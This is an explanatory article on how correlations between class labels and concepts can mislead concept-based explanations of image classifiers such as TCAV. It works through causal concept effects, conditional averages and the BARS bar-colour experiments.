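# Confounding between class labels and concepts in explanations of image classifiers

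## Concepts, class labels and what it means for a classifier to use a concept

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of categories called class labels, such as "bicycle", "zebra" or "melanoma". The many numbers a network computes with have no names, so researchers have built methods that describe its behaviour through concepts, which are properties of an image that a person can name, such as a colour, a texture or an object. A concept-based explanation might be that stripes matter for the label "zebra". Such explanations help people check whether a medical or driving system depends on something it should not. However, in most collections of photographs, some concepts tend to appear with a class without defining it. This is called class-concept confounding, and it can lead an explanation method to report that a classifier depends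 on a concept when the concept and the class only occur together in the data.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give a hypothetical example in which the presence of a car and the presence of a bicycle have a correlation of 0.8 across the training photographs. The photographs are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it learns to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures barely changes the output for "bicycle", but many explanation methods would still give cars as a reason for the label. Goyal and colleagues assumed both the correlation and the steady output rather than measuring them. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They describe the link between concepts and outputs as typically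 correlational, and imagine a bird classifier whose "red plumage" concept activates on every cardinal while the crest drives the prediction.

### Association, encoding and use

"Cars matter for the label bicycle" can mean three things. Cars may be associated with bicycles in the data, which anyone can check by counting photographs, without using the classifier. The network may encode cars, meaning that its internal values differ between images with a car and images without one. Or the classifier may use cars, meaning that its output changes when the car is changed and the rest of the image stays the same. This third sense is also called reliance, and it is what people usually want to know about.

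A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations. To find out whether a layer encodes a concept, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the concept from that layer's activations alone. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations contain information about the concept. If it fails, either the information is missing or the probe was too simple to extract it.

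A concept can be strongly associated with the label yet leave almost no trace in a network's activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half a hard one, which takes several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it, and more flexible probes did little better. In the paper's image experiments, the effect was milder. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet (an early image network), while shape was harder to decode at two of its layers than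 before training.

The more common mistake is to assume that a classifier uses a concept just because it encodes that concept. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, so a successful colour probe may reflect little more than the network's architecture. In the binary-digit experiment, networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label no better than chance, yet probes still recovered the easy feature with fairly high accuracy.

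A better-known case comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, these networks tend to predict the texture's category. But *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. AlexNet may still use the shape information it encodes when it classifies ordinary images. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the prediction when the two disagree, but not how much each contributes to ordinary recognition.

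The same gap appears in work on language, where *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes that models learn linguistic properties incidentally and that probe accuracy is a poor measure of what they rely on. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, attribute the difficulty to the probe being trained separately from the network, which may not use the same features. The activations may also contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftovers from earlier processing, which no later layer uses.

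A classifier can learn the features that define a class and still rely on spurious concepts, which are linked to the class without defining it. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the earlier layers of image classifiers that appeared to rely heavily on spurious concepts had still learned the defining features well enough. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images without the spurious link, matched or beat the best existing methods for correcting the problem.

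A classifier cannot use a concept without encoding it, because anything that affects the output must pass through the activations. But the activations may encode the concept in a form that a simple probe misses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the classifier does not use the concept.

### Changing an image and choosing an image

Goyal and colleagues represent the situation as a causal graph. Arrows run from the concepts (cars, bicycles, lighting, background) to the image, and another runs from the image to the classifier's output. A dashed line between the concepts represents an unobserved common cause, such as a city street, which brings both cars and bicycles into the image. The image is I = g(C₀, C₁, …, ε), where each C is a concept and ε covers everything else that affects the image, and the output is f(I).

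No arrow runs directly from a concept to the output because the classifier receives only pixels. A car can affect the output only through the image. The classifier f is also better understood than g, the whole process by which the world produces photographs. Anyone with access to the network can run f as often as they like, but nobody can write down g.

The dashed line makes it risky to compare images that happen to have a concept with images that don't. For example, suppose half the photographs contain a bicycle and half contain a car, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Then 45% contain both, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only a bicycle, and 5% contain only a car. Suppose also that the classifier's output for "bicycle" is 0.95 when there is a bicycle and 0.05 when there isn't, whether or not there is a car. The average output is then 0.86 for photographs with cars and 0.14 for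 those without. Cars have no effect on the output, and the gap of 0.72 arises because 90% of the photographs with cars also contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without.

An intervention sets the concept directly. In the invented example, we edit each photograph to produce one version with a car and one without, leave the bicycle unchanged, and run the classifier on both. The outputs are identical, so the difference is zero. In causal notation, the two settings are do(C₀ = 1) and do(C₀ = 0), and the average difference in output between them is the causal concept effect (CaCE).

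Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, made edits of this kind to real photographs. They removed single objects from pictures in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. A keyboard classifier should give a higher score to a picture with the monitor removed than to one with the keyboard removed. In one example, it scored the picture without the keyboard at 4.67 and the picture without the monitors at 1.99. Across all 80 object categories, the classifiers got this kind of ordering wrong in about 34% of cases. For the computer mouse, the error rate was above 90%, even though the classifier did very well on ordinary test images (an average precision of 0.88). Zebra, elephant and giraffe classifiers were both accurate and robust. Accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore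 a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

The approach doesn't require access to the network's internals. *OCCAM* (2026) applies it to classifiers that return only scores, removing one concept at a time and combining the resulting score changes across many images.

All of this assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails when concepts exclude one another. It is also harder to satisfy when one concept causes another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses portraits in which making a person no longer young also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. An edit that lets the hair turn grey measures the effect of age and its consequences, while one that holds the hair fixed measures reliance in the strict sense. Both are reasonable to measure, so a reported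 effect of "young" is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which edit produced it.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Editing photographs is laborious, so much of the field works with a network's activations instead. The best-known method of this kind comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). It requires a trained network, a set of images that show the concept and a set that do not. These concept images need not come from the training data; for some tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

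For a layer with m units, the activations on image x are a list of m numbers, a(x), or a point in m-dimensional space. Images with the concept and images without it form two groups of points, and a linear classifier finds a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit-length direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept. The two groups seldom separate cleanly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of these linear classifiers at 80–95%.

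The next step measures whether the class output rises along v. Let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes for the class from activations a. The directional derivative for image x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the change in the class score when the activations move a tiny distance ε along v, divided by ε. The right-hand side expresses the same quantity as the dot product of v and the gradient ∇h, the direction in which the score increases fastest. A positive S(x) means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score for that image.

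The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which that happens:

TCAV score = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

A score of 1 means that the step raises the output for every image in the class, and a score of 0 means that it raises it for none. Since any two sets of images will yield some vector, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV, typically 500 times, against new random images and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless directions, but not those that consistently represent something other than the intended concept.

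A simple example with two units shows how that could happen. One unit responds to bicycles, the other responds to cars, and the "bicycle" score is three times the first unit's activation, so its gradient is (3, 0). For a CAV that points purely along the car unit, (0, 1), the derivative is 0, as it should be. But if that vector tilts a few degrees towards the bicycle unit, the derivative becomes positive for every image, so the TCAV score for cars is 1.

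Goyal and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations. Nudging the activations along v is an intervention, and the response is a fact about the network. Correlation enters earlier, when a set of selected images determines v and a person labels it "car".

TCAV can also correctly identify which concept a classifier relies on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would drop if the network had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is only approximate. They also shuffled the pixels outside the captions in the images used to fit the caption vectors. This removed the cabs and cucumbers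 from those images and probably made the task easier than it would be with ordinary photographs.

### Whole classes, single images, and two kinds of error

A TCAV score describes a whole class. Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, mark which pixels of a single image affect the output most. Goyal and colleagues argue that class-wide explanations are much more vulnerable to confounding. The pixels of a single image completely determine the output, and there is no set of images across which cars and bicycles could be correlated. An explanation of a class has to summarise many images, so whatever tends to co-occur in them can affect the summary. They allow an exception for pixel methods that blank out part of an image and fill the gap using a model trained on data. If that model has learned to put cars next to bicycles, it could reintroduce the confounding.

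When a saliency map is used to explain a single image, however, it only marks a place in the image, and the viewer still has to work out which concept is there. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps for the captioned pictures and asked how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

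Confounding produces two errors in class-wide explanations. One is to credit a concept that the classifier ignores, as with the cars in the bicycle example. Goyal and colleagues also produced this error in practice, when TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76 for a classifier of coloured bars whose output did not respond to colour. Anyone who believes such a score will try to repair a fault that does not exist. The other error is to overstate the effect of a concept that the classifier partly relies on. When colour and class were more strongly linked, the bars classifier did respond to colour. The true effect was 0.58, but comparing average outputs between the two colours gave 1.00. Such an overstatement matters to anyone deciding which of several faults to fix first.

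TCAV scores can lead to the second error even without confounding, because they are easily mistaken for effect sizes. The score depends only on the sign of S(x) for each image, so a concept that slightly raises the output on every image gets a 1, the same as a concept that completely determines the label.

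## Testing reliance by changing the concept, and why simple averages mislead

Unlike a TCAV score, the causal concept effect gives the size of an effect. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier f that returns a probability for the class, Goyal and colleagues define it as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over a set of images I, first with the concept on in every image and then with it off. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same definition. Because f is a probability, the effect lies between −1 and 1, and a CaCE of 0.3 means switching the concept on raises the probability of the class by 30 percentage points on average.

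A cheaper method leaves the images alone. It sorts them into those with the concept and those without, and subtracts one average output from the other:

ConExp = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

ConExp is short for "conditional expectation" and is also known as the conditional difference. The two formulas differ only in the word "do", but ConExp is the comparison that gave cars an apparent effect of 0.72 in the bicycle example.

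### Recolouring the bars

To see how far apart the two can be, Goyal and colleagues needed images in which they could change a concept perfectly. Their BARS dataset contains synthetic images of a single bar each. The class label is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept under test is its colour, red or green. They made several versions with different shares of red bars in each class, and trained a small network with three fully connected layers on each version to tell horizontal from vertical.

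For each test image, we record the network's output for "horizontal", redraw the same bar in the other colour, and record the output again. We then subtract the output for the green version from the output for the red version and average these differences over all the test bars.

The difference always has to be the output for green minus the output for red, whichever colour the bar had originally. Suppose a network's output is 0.5 higher for red bars, and someone instead subtracts the original output from the edited one. Bars that started out red would give −0.5 and those that started out green +0.5. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the average would be zero, and the network would appear to ignore colour.

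When both colours were equally common in both classes, the CaCE of colour was zero, and colour did not explain the predictions according to TCAV either. The table gives results for four versions with unbalanced colours. In the 99/1 version, for example, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. All scores are for the output "horizontal". Since the two outputs sum to one, the CaCE for "vertical" has the same size and the opposite sign.

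| Red share of horizontal / vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| 98/2 | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| 99/1 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 99/50 | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 |

Goyal and colleagues describe a fifth version, 90/10, in their text but not in their table. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so the CaCE was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. The TCAV scores are probably high because a vector fitted to colour also responds to orientation.

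ConExp is too high in every row, even at 60/40, where the network does not respond to colour at all.

The effect of 0.585 at 99/1 may understate the network's reliance on colour, because recolouring a typical bar makes its colour and orientation point to different classes. A red horizontal bar that turns green has the colour of a typical vertical bar but the orientation of a horizontal one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same conflict in a face classifier that relied on both hair colour and sex. After an edit to one, the other still pointed to the original class, and whether the decision flipped was close to chance. On BARS, an effect slightly above 0.5 would fit a network that gives colour and orientation about equal weight. The effect could reach 1 only if the network followed colour and ignored orientation.

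Ordinary test accuracy would do little to reveal this. If the test bars have the same 99/1 split, colour and orientation agree on 99% of them. A network could get almost all of those right while doing no better than chance on the remaining 1%.

### Where the extra effect comes from

The published figures are enough to work out most of the gap between ConExp and CaCE. Goyal and colleagues do not report the result of the calculation below.

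Let C be 1 for a red bar and 0 for a green one, and let Y be 1 for a horizontal bar and 0 for a vertical one. Suppose that colour and orientation each add a fixed amount to the output for "horizontal":

f = a + tC + bY

Here a is the output for a green vertical bar, t is the amount that red adds, and b is the amount that being horizontal adds. Recolouring a bar changes C but not Y, so the output changes by t for every bar, and CaCE = t.

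ConExp needs the average output for each colour. Among the red bars, it is a + t + b·P(Y = 1 | C = 1), where the last factor is the share of red bars that are horizontal. Among the green bars, it is a + b·P(Y = 1 | C = 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives

ConExp = t + b[P(Y = 1 | C = 1) − P(Y = 1 | C = 0)]

The first term is the real effect of colour. The second is the error, which equals the network's reliance on orientation (b) times how much more often red bars are horizontal than green bars are. The error is zero if either factor is zero. Otherwise, for a given set of images, it grows with b, so it is largest for a network that has learned the right feature well.

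A perfect classifier that does not use colour has t = 0 and b = 1, so its ConExp is the expression in the square brackets. If the classes are equally common, this is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 at 60/40, close to the reported 0.213. It rises to 0.80 at 90/10 and 0.98 at 99/1. The network that Goyal and colleagues trained at 99/1 had a true effect of 0.585 and a ConExp of 1.000. ConExp therefore barely separates a network that does not use colour from one that depends on it heavily.

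To apply the formula to the other networks, we need a value for b. For simplicity, we assume the network is certain when colour and orientation agree, outputting 1 for a red horizontal bar and 0 for a green vertical one. Then a = 0 and b = 1 − t. In the next table, we use the measured CaCE as t and assume that the test bars have the same colour shares as the training bars.

| Version | ConExp of a perfect colour-blind classifier (arithmetic) | ConExp from the formula with the measured CaCE (arithmetic) | Reported ConExp |
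|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 98/2 | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| 99/1 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 99/50 | 0.645 | 0.785 | 0.699 |

The formula comes within about 0.01 of the reported figure in the first three rows. At 99/1, however, we can't use it to reliably recover the true effect, t, from ConExp without editing images, because it reduces to ConExp = 0.98 + 0.02t. ConExp then varies by only 0.02 between no reliance on colour and complete reliance, so an error of 0.01 in ConExp would shift the estimate of t by 0.5. Solving for t from the reported ConExp of 1.000 gives an effect of 1, not 0.585.

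ConExp can also understate a network's reliance on colour. Suppose a network with t = 0.2 and b = 0.8 is tested on bars collected elsewhere, where 37.5% of the horizontal bars and 62.5% of the vertical ones are red. The bracketed expression is now −0.25, so ConExp is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The two averages are identical even though the network relies on colour.

### When colour matters more for some bars than for others

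At 99/50, the formula gives 0.785 but the reported figure is 0.699, a gap too large to be due to rounding. The likely cause is the assumption that colour shifts the output by the same amount for horizontal and vertical bars. In this version, half of the vertical bars were red but only 1% of the horizontal bars were green, so the network had far more chances to learn that a red bar can be vertical than that a green bar can be horizontal.

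An effect of one concept that depends on another is called an interaction, and allowing for one can account for the miss. Keep the outputs of 1 for red horizontal bars and 0 for green vertical ones, and let x be the output for a green horizontal bar and y the output for a red vertical bar. Recolouring changes the output by 1 − x for horizontal bars and by y for vertical ones. With equal classes, the two reported figures give two equations:

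CaCE = [(1 − x) + y] / 2 = 0.395

ConExp = 0.664 + 0.336y − 0.020x = 0.699

In the second equation, 0.664 and 0.336 are the shares of red bars that are horizontal and vertical, and 0.020 is the share of green bars that are horizontal. The solution is x ≈ 0.33 and y ≈ 0.12. Colour would then change the output by about 0.67 for horizontal bars and 0.12 for vertical ones.

This explanation again rests on arithmetic, and two unknowns can usually be made to fit two figures, so the fit proves little. Separate effects for the two orientations would settle the question, but Goyal and colleagues do not report them. The explanation has some support, because both solutions are possible probabilities and the larger effect is for the bars that had fewer counterexamples in the training data.

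When the red shares of the two classes add up to 100%, as they do at 98/2 and 99/1, both CaCE and ConExp depend on x and y only through the difference y − x. The simple formula then gives the right ConExp whether or not colour matters equally for both orientations, so the good matches at these settings don't show that those networks had no interaction.

### The same error outside BARS

Methods that divide credit among a program's inputs can make the same mistake. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first and ignores the second. In their data, the two inputs always have the same value. They compute Shapley values by revealing the inputs one at a time and averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. The method must fill in values for the inputs not yet revealed.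 If it takes them from cases that match the revealed inputs, as ConExp in effect does, then when both inputs are 1 the ignored input gets a credit of 1/4, half the total. If it takes them from the whole dataset, regardless of what has been revealed, the ignored input gets no credit.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the second choice is right because it corresponds to an intervention, which sets one input and leaves the others with their usual distribution. SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, had adopted that choice only as an approximation to the first. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, and Janzing and colleagues argue that this made the explanations worse. Their remedy is harder to apply to images because a concept such as "car" is not an input to the classifier. A program can overwrite an input directly, but to change a concept, someone has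 to produce an altered picture.

The choice of method can also change what an engineer does next. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, trained two networks to classify faces by gender and examined their errors. On portraits of parliamentarians from Africa and Scandinavia, both networks did much worse on dark-skinned women than on any other group. This seems to implicate skin colour, but skin colour is linked to hair length in these portraits, and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair.

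The researchers therefore generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and gender, and had people label them. Skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, makeup and age had significant effects. Comparing group averages suggests adding more dark-skinned women to the training set, whereas the matched faces suggest adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races. This study measured error rates rather than the output for a class, but the same reasoning applies.

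Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of ConExp on text in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that only one aspect of the meal (the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise) changed, and obtained 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews. To measure the actual effect of each edit, they compared a model's predicted star ratings for the two versions of the review. They then checked how well several explanation methods, including ConExp, could predict those effects.

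Two methods that used estimated labels for all four aspects did better than ConExp, which used only the aspect under test. One was a simple baseline that looks for another real review with the labels the edited review should have. However, confounding may not explain all of ConExp's disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues scored the methods on individual reviews, and ConExp predicts the same effect for every review, so it would lose points even on data without confounding.

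### Correcting the averages without editing

The success of that baseline points to a way of removing the error without editing anything, which is to compare like with like. On BARS, this means subtracting the average output for green horizontal bars from the average for red horizontal bars, doing the same for the vertical bars, and weighting the two differences by how common each orientation is. This is called backdoor adjustment:

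E[f | do(C = c)] = Σ E[f | C = c, Y = y] · P(Y = y)

The sum runs over the two orientations. It gives the right answer on BARS, even when there are interactions, because orientation is the only thing linked to colour. Testing the network on a set with the same colour shares in both classes gives the same result, because the expression in the square brackets is then zero and ConExp equals CaCE.

The method runs short of images when the confounding is worst. Among 1,000 test bars at 99/1, only about five would be green and horizontal and another five red and vertical, and the whole estimate would depend on those ten. At 100/0 there would be none, so reweighting could not help, but it would still be possible to recolour the bars.

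Photographs pose a further problem because the adjustment needs a label for every concept that both affects the image and is linked to the one under test. Goyal and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee this, but believe that controlling for some of the confounding is usually better than controlling for none. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who adjusted their own results with a regression, say the adjustment should leave out anything that the concept itself influences, since including it would absorb part of the effect being measured. Adjusting for every available label can therefore make the estimate worse.

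### What it means to change one concept alone

CaCE avoids these difficulties only if the edit changes the concept and nothing else. That is easy on BARS, where a program draws the bar, but harder with faces. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, their image generator often added a beard as well. When they made dark-skinned men look female, it tended to add earrings.

A careless edit brings back the error in ConExp. Suppose that switching the concept on also switches on a second concept, with an effect of b, in a share q of the images. By the same arithmetic as before, the measured effect is t + bq, but the link between the two concepts now comes from the editing tool instead of the photographs.

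Balakrishnan and colleagues could adjust for beards because people had labelled them, but nobody had labelled the earrings. A network may well use earrings to recognise women. If so, the earrings would have made dark-skinned women in the generated faces easier to classify and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. This possibility weakens the finding that skin colour has a negligible effect, though the finding still shows how much the original comparison depended on hair length.

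Researchers also disagree about whether the rest of the image should stay the same when one concept is changed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that explanation methods usually ignore that changing one feature may change another in the real world. It proposes measuring a feature's total effect, then splitting it into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of an object from the values fed into the program. They argue that only the input values matter for explaining the program, so nobody needs to know how the features affect one another in the world.

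Of the two, only Janzing and colleagues' approach measures reliance. The total effect is more useful for predicting how the outputs would shift if the world changed. On BARS the two give the same result, because a bar's colour does not affect its orientation.

Even a perfect edit requires a clear choice of what replaces the concept. BARS has only two colours, so removing red means adding green, and comparing red with blue might give a different result. In the restaurant reviews, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while changing it from good to not mentioned lowered the rating by only 0.82. Both figures measure an effect of good food, so researchers should always name the two states they compared.

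### Which images to average over

Goyal and colleagues let the user choose which images to average over, and these images need not resemble the training data. For example, someone investigating a classifier's mistakes could average over only the misclassified images.

If a concept has the same effect on every image, the average effect doesn't depend on the mix of images. If there is an interaction, the mix can change the average a great deal. With the effects worked out above for 99/50 (about 0.67 for horizontal bars and 0.12 for vertical ones), the average is 0.395 when the classes are equal in size. In a test set where 90% of the bars are vertical, the same network would have a CaCE of about 0.18. Balakrishnan and colleagues say an advantage of experiments is that their results are a property of the algorithm and do not depend on the population. That is true of the network's response to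 each image, but an average of differing responses does depend on the population. Their own networks had such interactions, since the gap in errors between men and women was fairly steady among adults but varied for children and older people.

An average can also hide reliance completely. If a concept raises the output by 0.4 on half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, CaCE is zero even though every output changes. This is unlikely to explain the zeros on BARS, where opposite effects would have to cancel to three decimal places at 60/40. In less tidy data, though, looking at the individual differences, or averaging their absolute values, can show whether a classifier with a CaCE of zero ignores the concept.

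The average also combines two questions that someone may want to keep apart: whether adding the concept is enough to produce the label, and whether removing it is enough to lose the label. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* separates them with the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that, for images without the concept that the classifier does not give the label, it would predict the label if they had the concept. Users can calculate it for a single image or a group. In one example, adding glasses to a man's portrait did not stop a classifier from labelling him young, but making his hair grey did.

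The two questions can have very different answers. By the same 99/50 arithmetic, painting a green vertical bar red raises the output for "horizontal" only from 0 to about 0.12, which is seldom enough to make the network call the bar horizontal. Painting a red horizontal bar green lowers the output from 1 to about 0.33, which would usually be enough to make the network call it vertical.

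## Why concept activation vectors credit a concept that the classifier ignores

On the 90/10 version of BARS, the network ignored colour, yet TCAV gave colour the highest possible score. The formula for ConExp's error can't explain this, because TCAV never compares the outputs for red and green bars. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the CAV leads to that score.

### A network with two units

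Let Y be +1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one, and let C be +1 for a red bar and −1 for a green one. Both orientations and both colours are equally common, and the correlation between Y and C is r. In the 90/10 version of BARS r is 0.8, and in the 60/40 version it is 0.2. The layer under test has two units:

a₁ = Y + noise with variance s₁

a₂ = C + noise with variance s₂

The rest of the network computes the score for "horizontal" from a₁ alone, as h(a) = k·a₁ with k > 0. Recolouring a bar changes a₂ but not the score, so the network encodes colour without using it. The gradient of the score is (k, 0).

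The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the green bars from those of the red bars. Among red bars, a₁ averages r, because red bars are more often horizontal, and a₂ averages 1. Among green bars, the averages are −r and −1. The difference is (2r, 2), so the CAV points along (r, 1).

Most users fit a linear classifier instead. Least-squares regression is a convenient stand-in, since it has an exact solution. It looks for the weights on a₁ and a₂ that best predict C, and these are w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ holds the variances and covariance of the two units and c holds the covariance of each unit with C:

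Σ = [1 + s₁, r; r, 1 + s₂] and c = (r, 1)

Up to a constant, multiplying out gives

w = ((1 + s₂)r − r, (1 + s₁) − r²) = (r·s₂, 1 + s₁ − r²)

The first entry would be zero if a₂ measured colour without noise (s₂ = 0). When a₂ is noisy, the regression also uses orientation to predict colour, because the two are correlated. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a common variant, ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In this formula the penalty has the same effect as extra noise in both units, so it tilts the CAV further towards orientation.

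With s₁ = s₂ = 0.1, the results are as follows. The derivative is the gradient times the CAV, scaled to unit length.

| Correlation r | How the CAV is fitted | Direction | Angle from the colour axis | Derivative of the "horizontal" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Mean difference | (0.8, 1) | 39° | 0.62k |
| 0.8 | Least squares | (0.08, 0.46) | 10° | 0.17k |
| 0.2 | Mean difference | (0.2, 1) | 11° | 0.20k |
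| 0.2 | Least squares | (0.02, 1.06) | 1° | 0.02k |

The derivative is positive in every row and the same for every image, so the TCAV score for colour is 1.0 in all four cases.

The CAV includes part of the class direction. It is labeled "red", but a step along it also moves the network's representation toward a more horizontal bar, and the network's output responds to that part of the step. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem for mean-difference CAVs. When the labels for a spurious concept are correlated with the concepts that define the class, the CAV points along a mixture of the two.

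### What counting signs throws away

In the last row of the table, the CAV is only one degree off the colour axis, and the derivative along the CAV is about 2% of the derivative along the orientation axis. TCAV scores both directions 1.0 because it counts only how many derivatives are positive.

This fault is separate from the tilt, and fixing either one leaves the other in place. Reporting the size of the derivative would expose the false credit in the last row, where the derivative is tiny. It would help much less in the first row, where the derivative for colour is 62% of that for orientation.

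*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) studies what sign counting does to a concept with little or no influence. The derivative for such a concept is close to zero, so tiny differences between one fitted CAV and the next can flip its sign for every image. Collecting more concept images shrinks the CAV's variance in proportion to one over the number of images, but the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The two-unit network behaves this way when r = 0. With more images, the CAV gets closer to the colour axis, but in any one fit it is as likely to tilt towards "horizontal" as away from it.

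When the concept images are confounded, adding more of them makes the problem worse. Suppose r = 0.2 and each CAV is the mean difference between ten red and ten green bars. By a standard sampling calculation, about 81% of such CAVs lean towards "horizontal". With fifty bars of each colour, about 97% do. The extra images make the fit settle more consistently on a direction that includes orientation.

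Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets how steeply the curve rises. A derivative near zero then counts as about one half. In the two-unit network with k = 1 and α = 1, the last row of the table would score 0.51, the first row 0.73, and a step along the orientation axis 0.84. The order is now sensible, but the first row's score still makes colour look like a concept that the network uses.

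### Why real scores fall short of 1.0

A single CAV in the two-unit network can only score 0 or 1, because the gradient is the same for every image. Nicolson and colleagues note that this also happens in real networks at any layer where the class score is just a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and they exclude such layers from their tests. But Goyal and colleagues report a score of 0.76 for colour at 60/40, so the result must vary between CAVs or between images.

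One possibility is to average the scores from several CAVs, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) defines as the multi-run TCAV score. If 81% of the CAVs score 1 and the rest score 0, the multi-run score is 0.81. At r = 0.8, practically every CAV fitted to twenty bars would lean towards "horizontal", so the average would be 1.0.

Alternatively, the gradient may vary from image to image. Suppose it is (k, g), where g is the score's local sensitivity to the colour unit and averages zero across images. With a mean-difference CAV, the derivative is positive when r·k + g > 0. If g is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.28k, this happens for 76% of images at r = 0.2 and 99.8% at r = 0.8. A network could have this sensitivity and still give the same output after recolouring, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the underlying score changes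 slightly.

Both accounts roughly reproduce the published scores of 0.76 at 60/40 and 1.0 at 90/10, but this is not strong evidence for either, since each has a number that can be adjusted to fit. The spread of scores across CAVs would distinguish them, because averaging produces a mixture of zeros and ones, whereas varying gradients produce many scores near 0.76. This is a reason to publish the spread along with any TCAV score. Under both accounts, the network does not rely on colour at all, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that it relies on colour less than it would with a score of 1.0.

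### Colour on balanced bars

Even without confounding between colour and orientation, TCAV can rate colour as significant for a classifier that ignores it. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested TCAV on a balanced version of BARS. Their three-layer network classified every test bar correctly. Changing the colour of the test bars moved its output by 0.0011 on average, so it effectively ignored colour. Yet CAVs for colour separated red bars from green ones perfectly at every layer, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three.

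The sign of the influence was also inconsistent, as colour appeared to raise the class output in the first two layers and lower it in the third. Recolouring a bar has only one effect on the output, so a contradiction like this is itself a reason to doubt the explanation.

The data here contain no correlation for the CAV to pick up, so sign counting is the likelier cause. A trained network's response to an irrelevant concept is rarely exactly zero. If the gradient were (1, 0.001) for every image, a CAV exactly along the colour axis would have a derivative of 0.001 for every image and a TCAV score of 1.0. The significance test would not catch this, because it does not measure whether an effect is large enough to matter. Schrouff and colleagues compared the scores with those from CAVs fitted to shuffled concept labels, and a tiny effect with a consistent sign can differ clearly from those. (They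 also found that Kim and colleagues' original paper describes a test against 0.5, while its published code tests against scores from random CAVs.)

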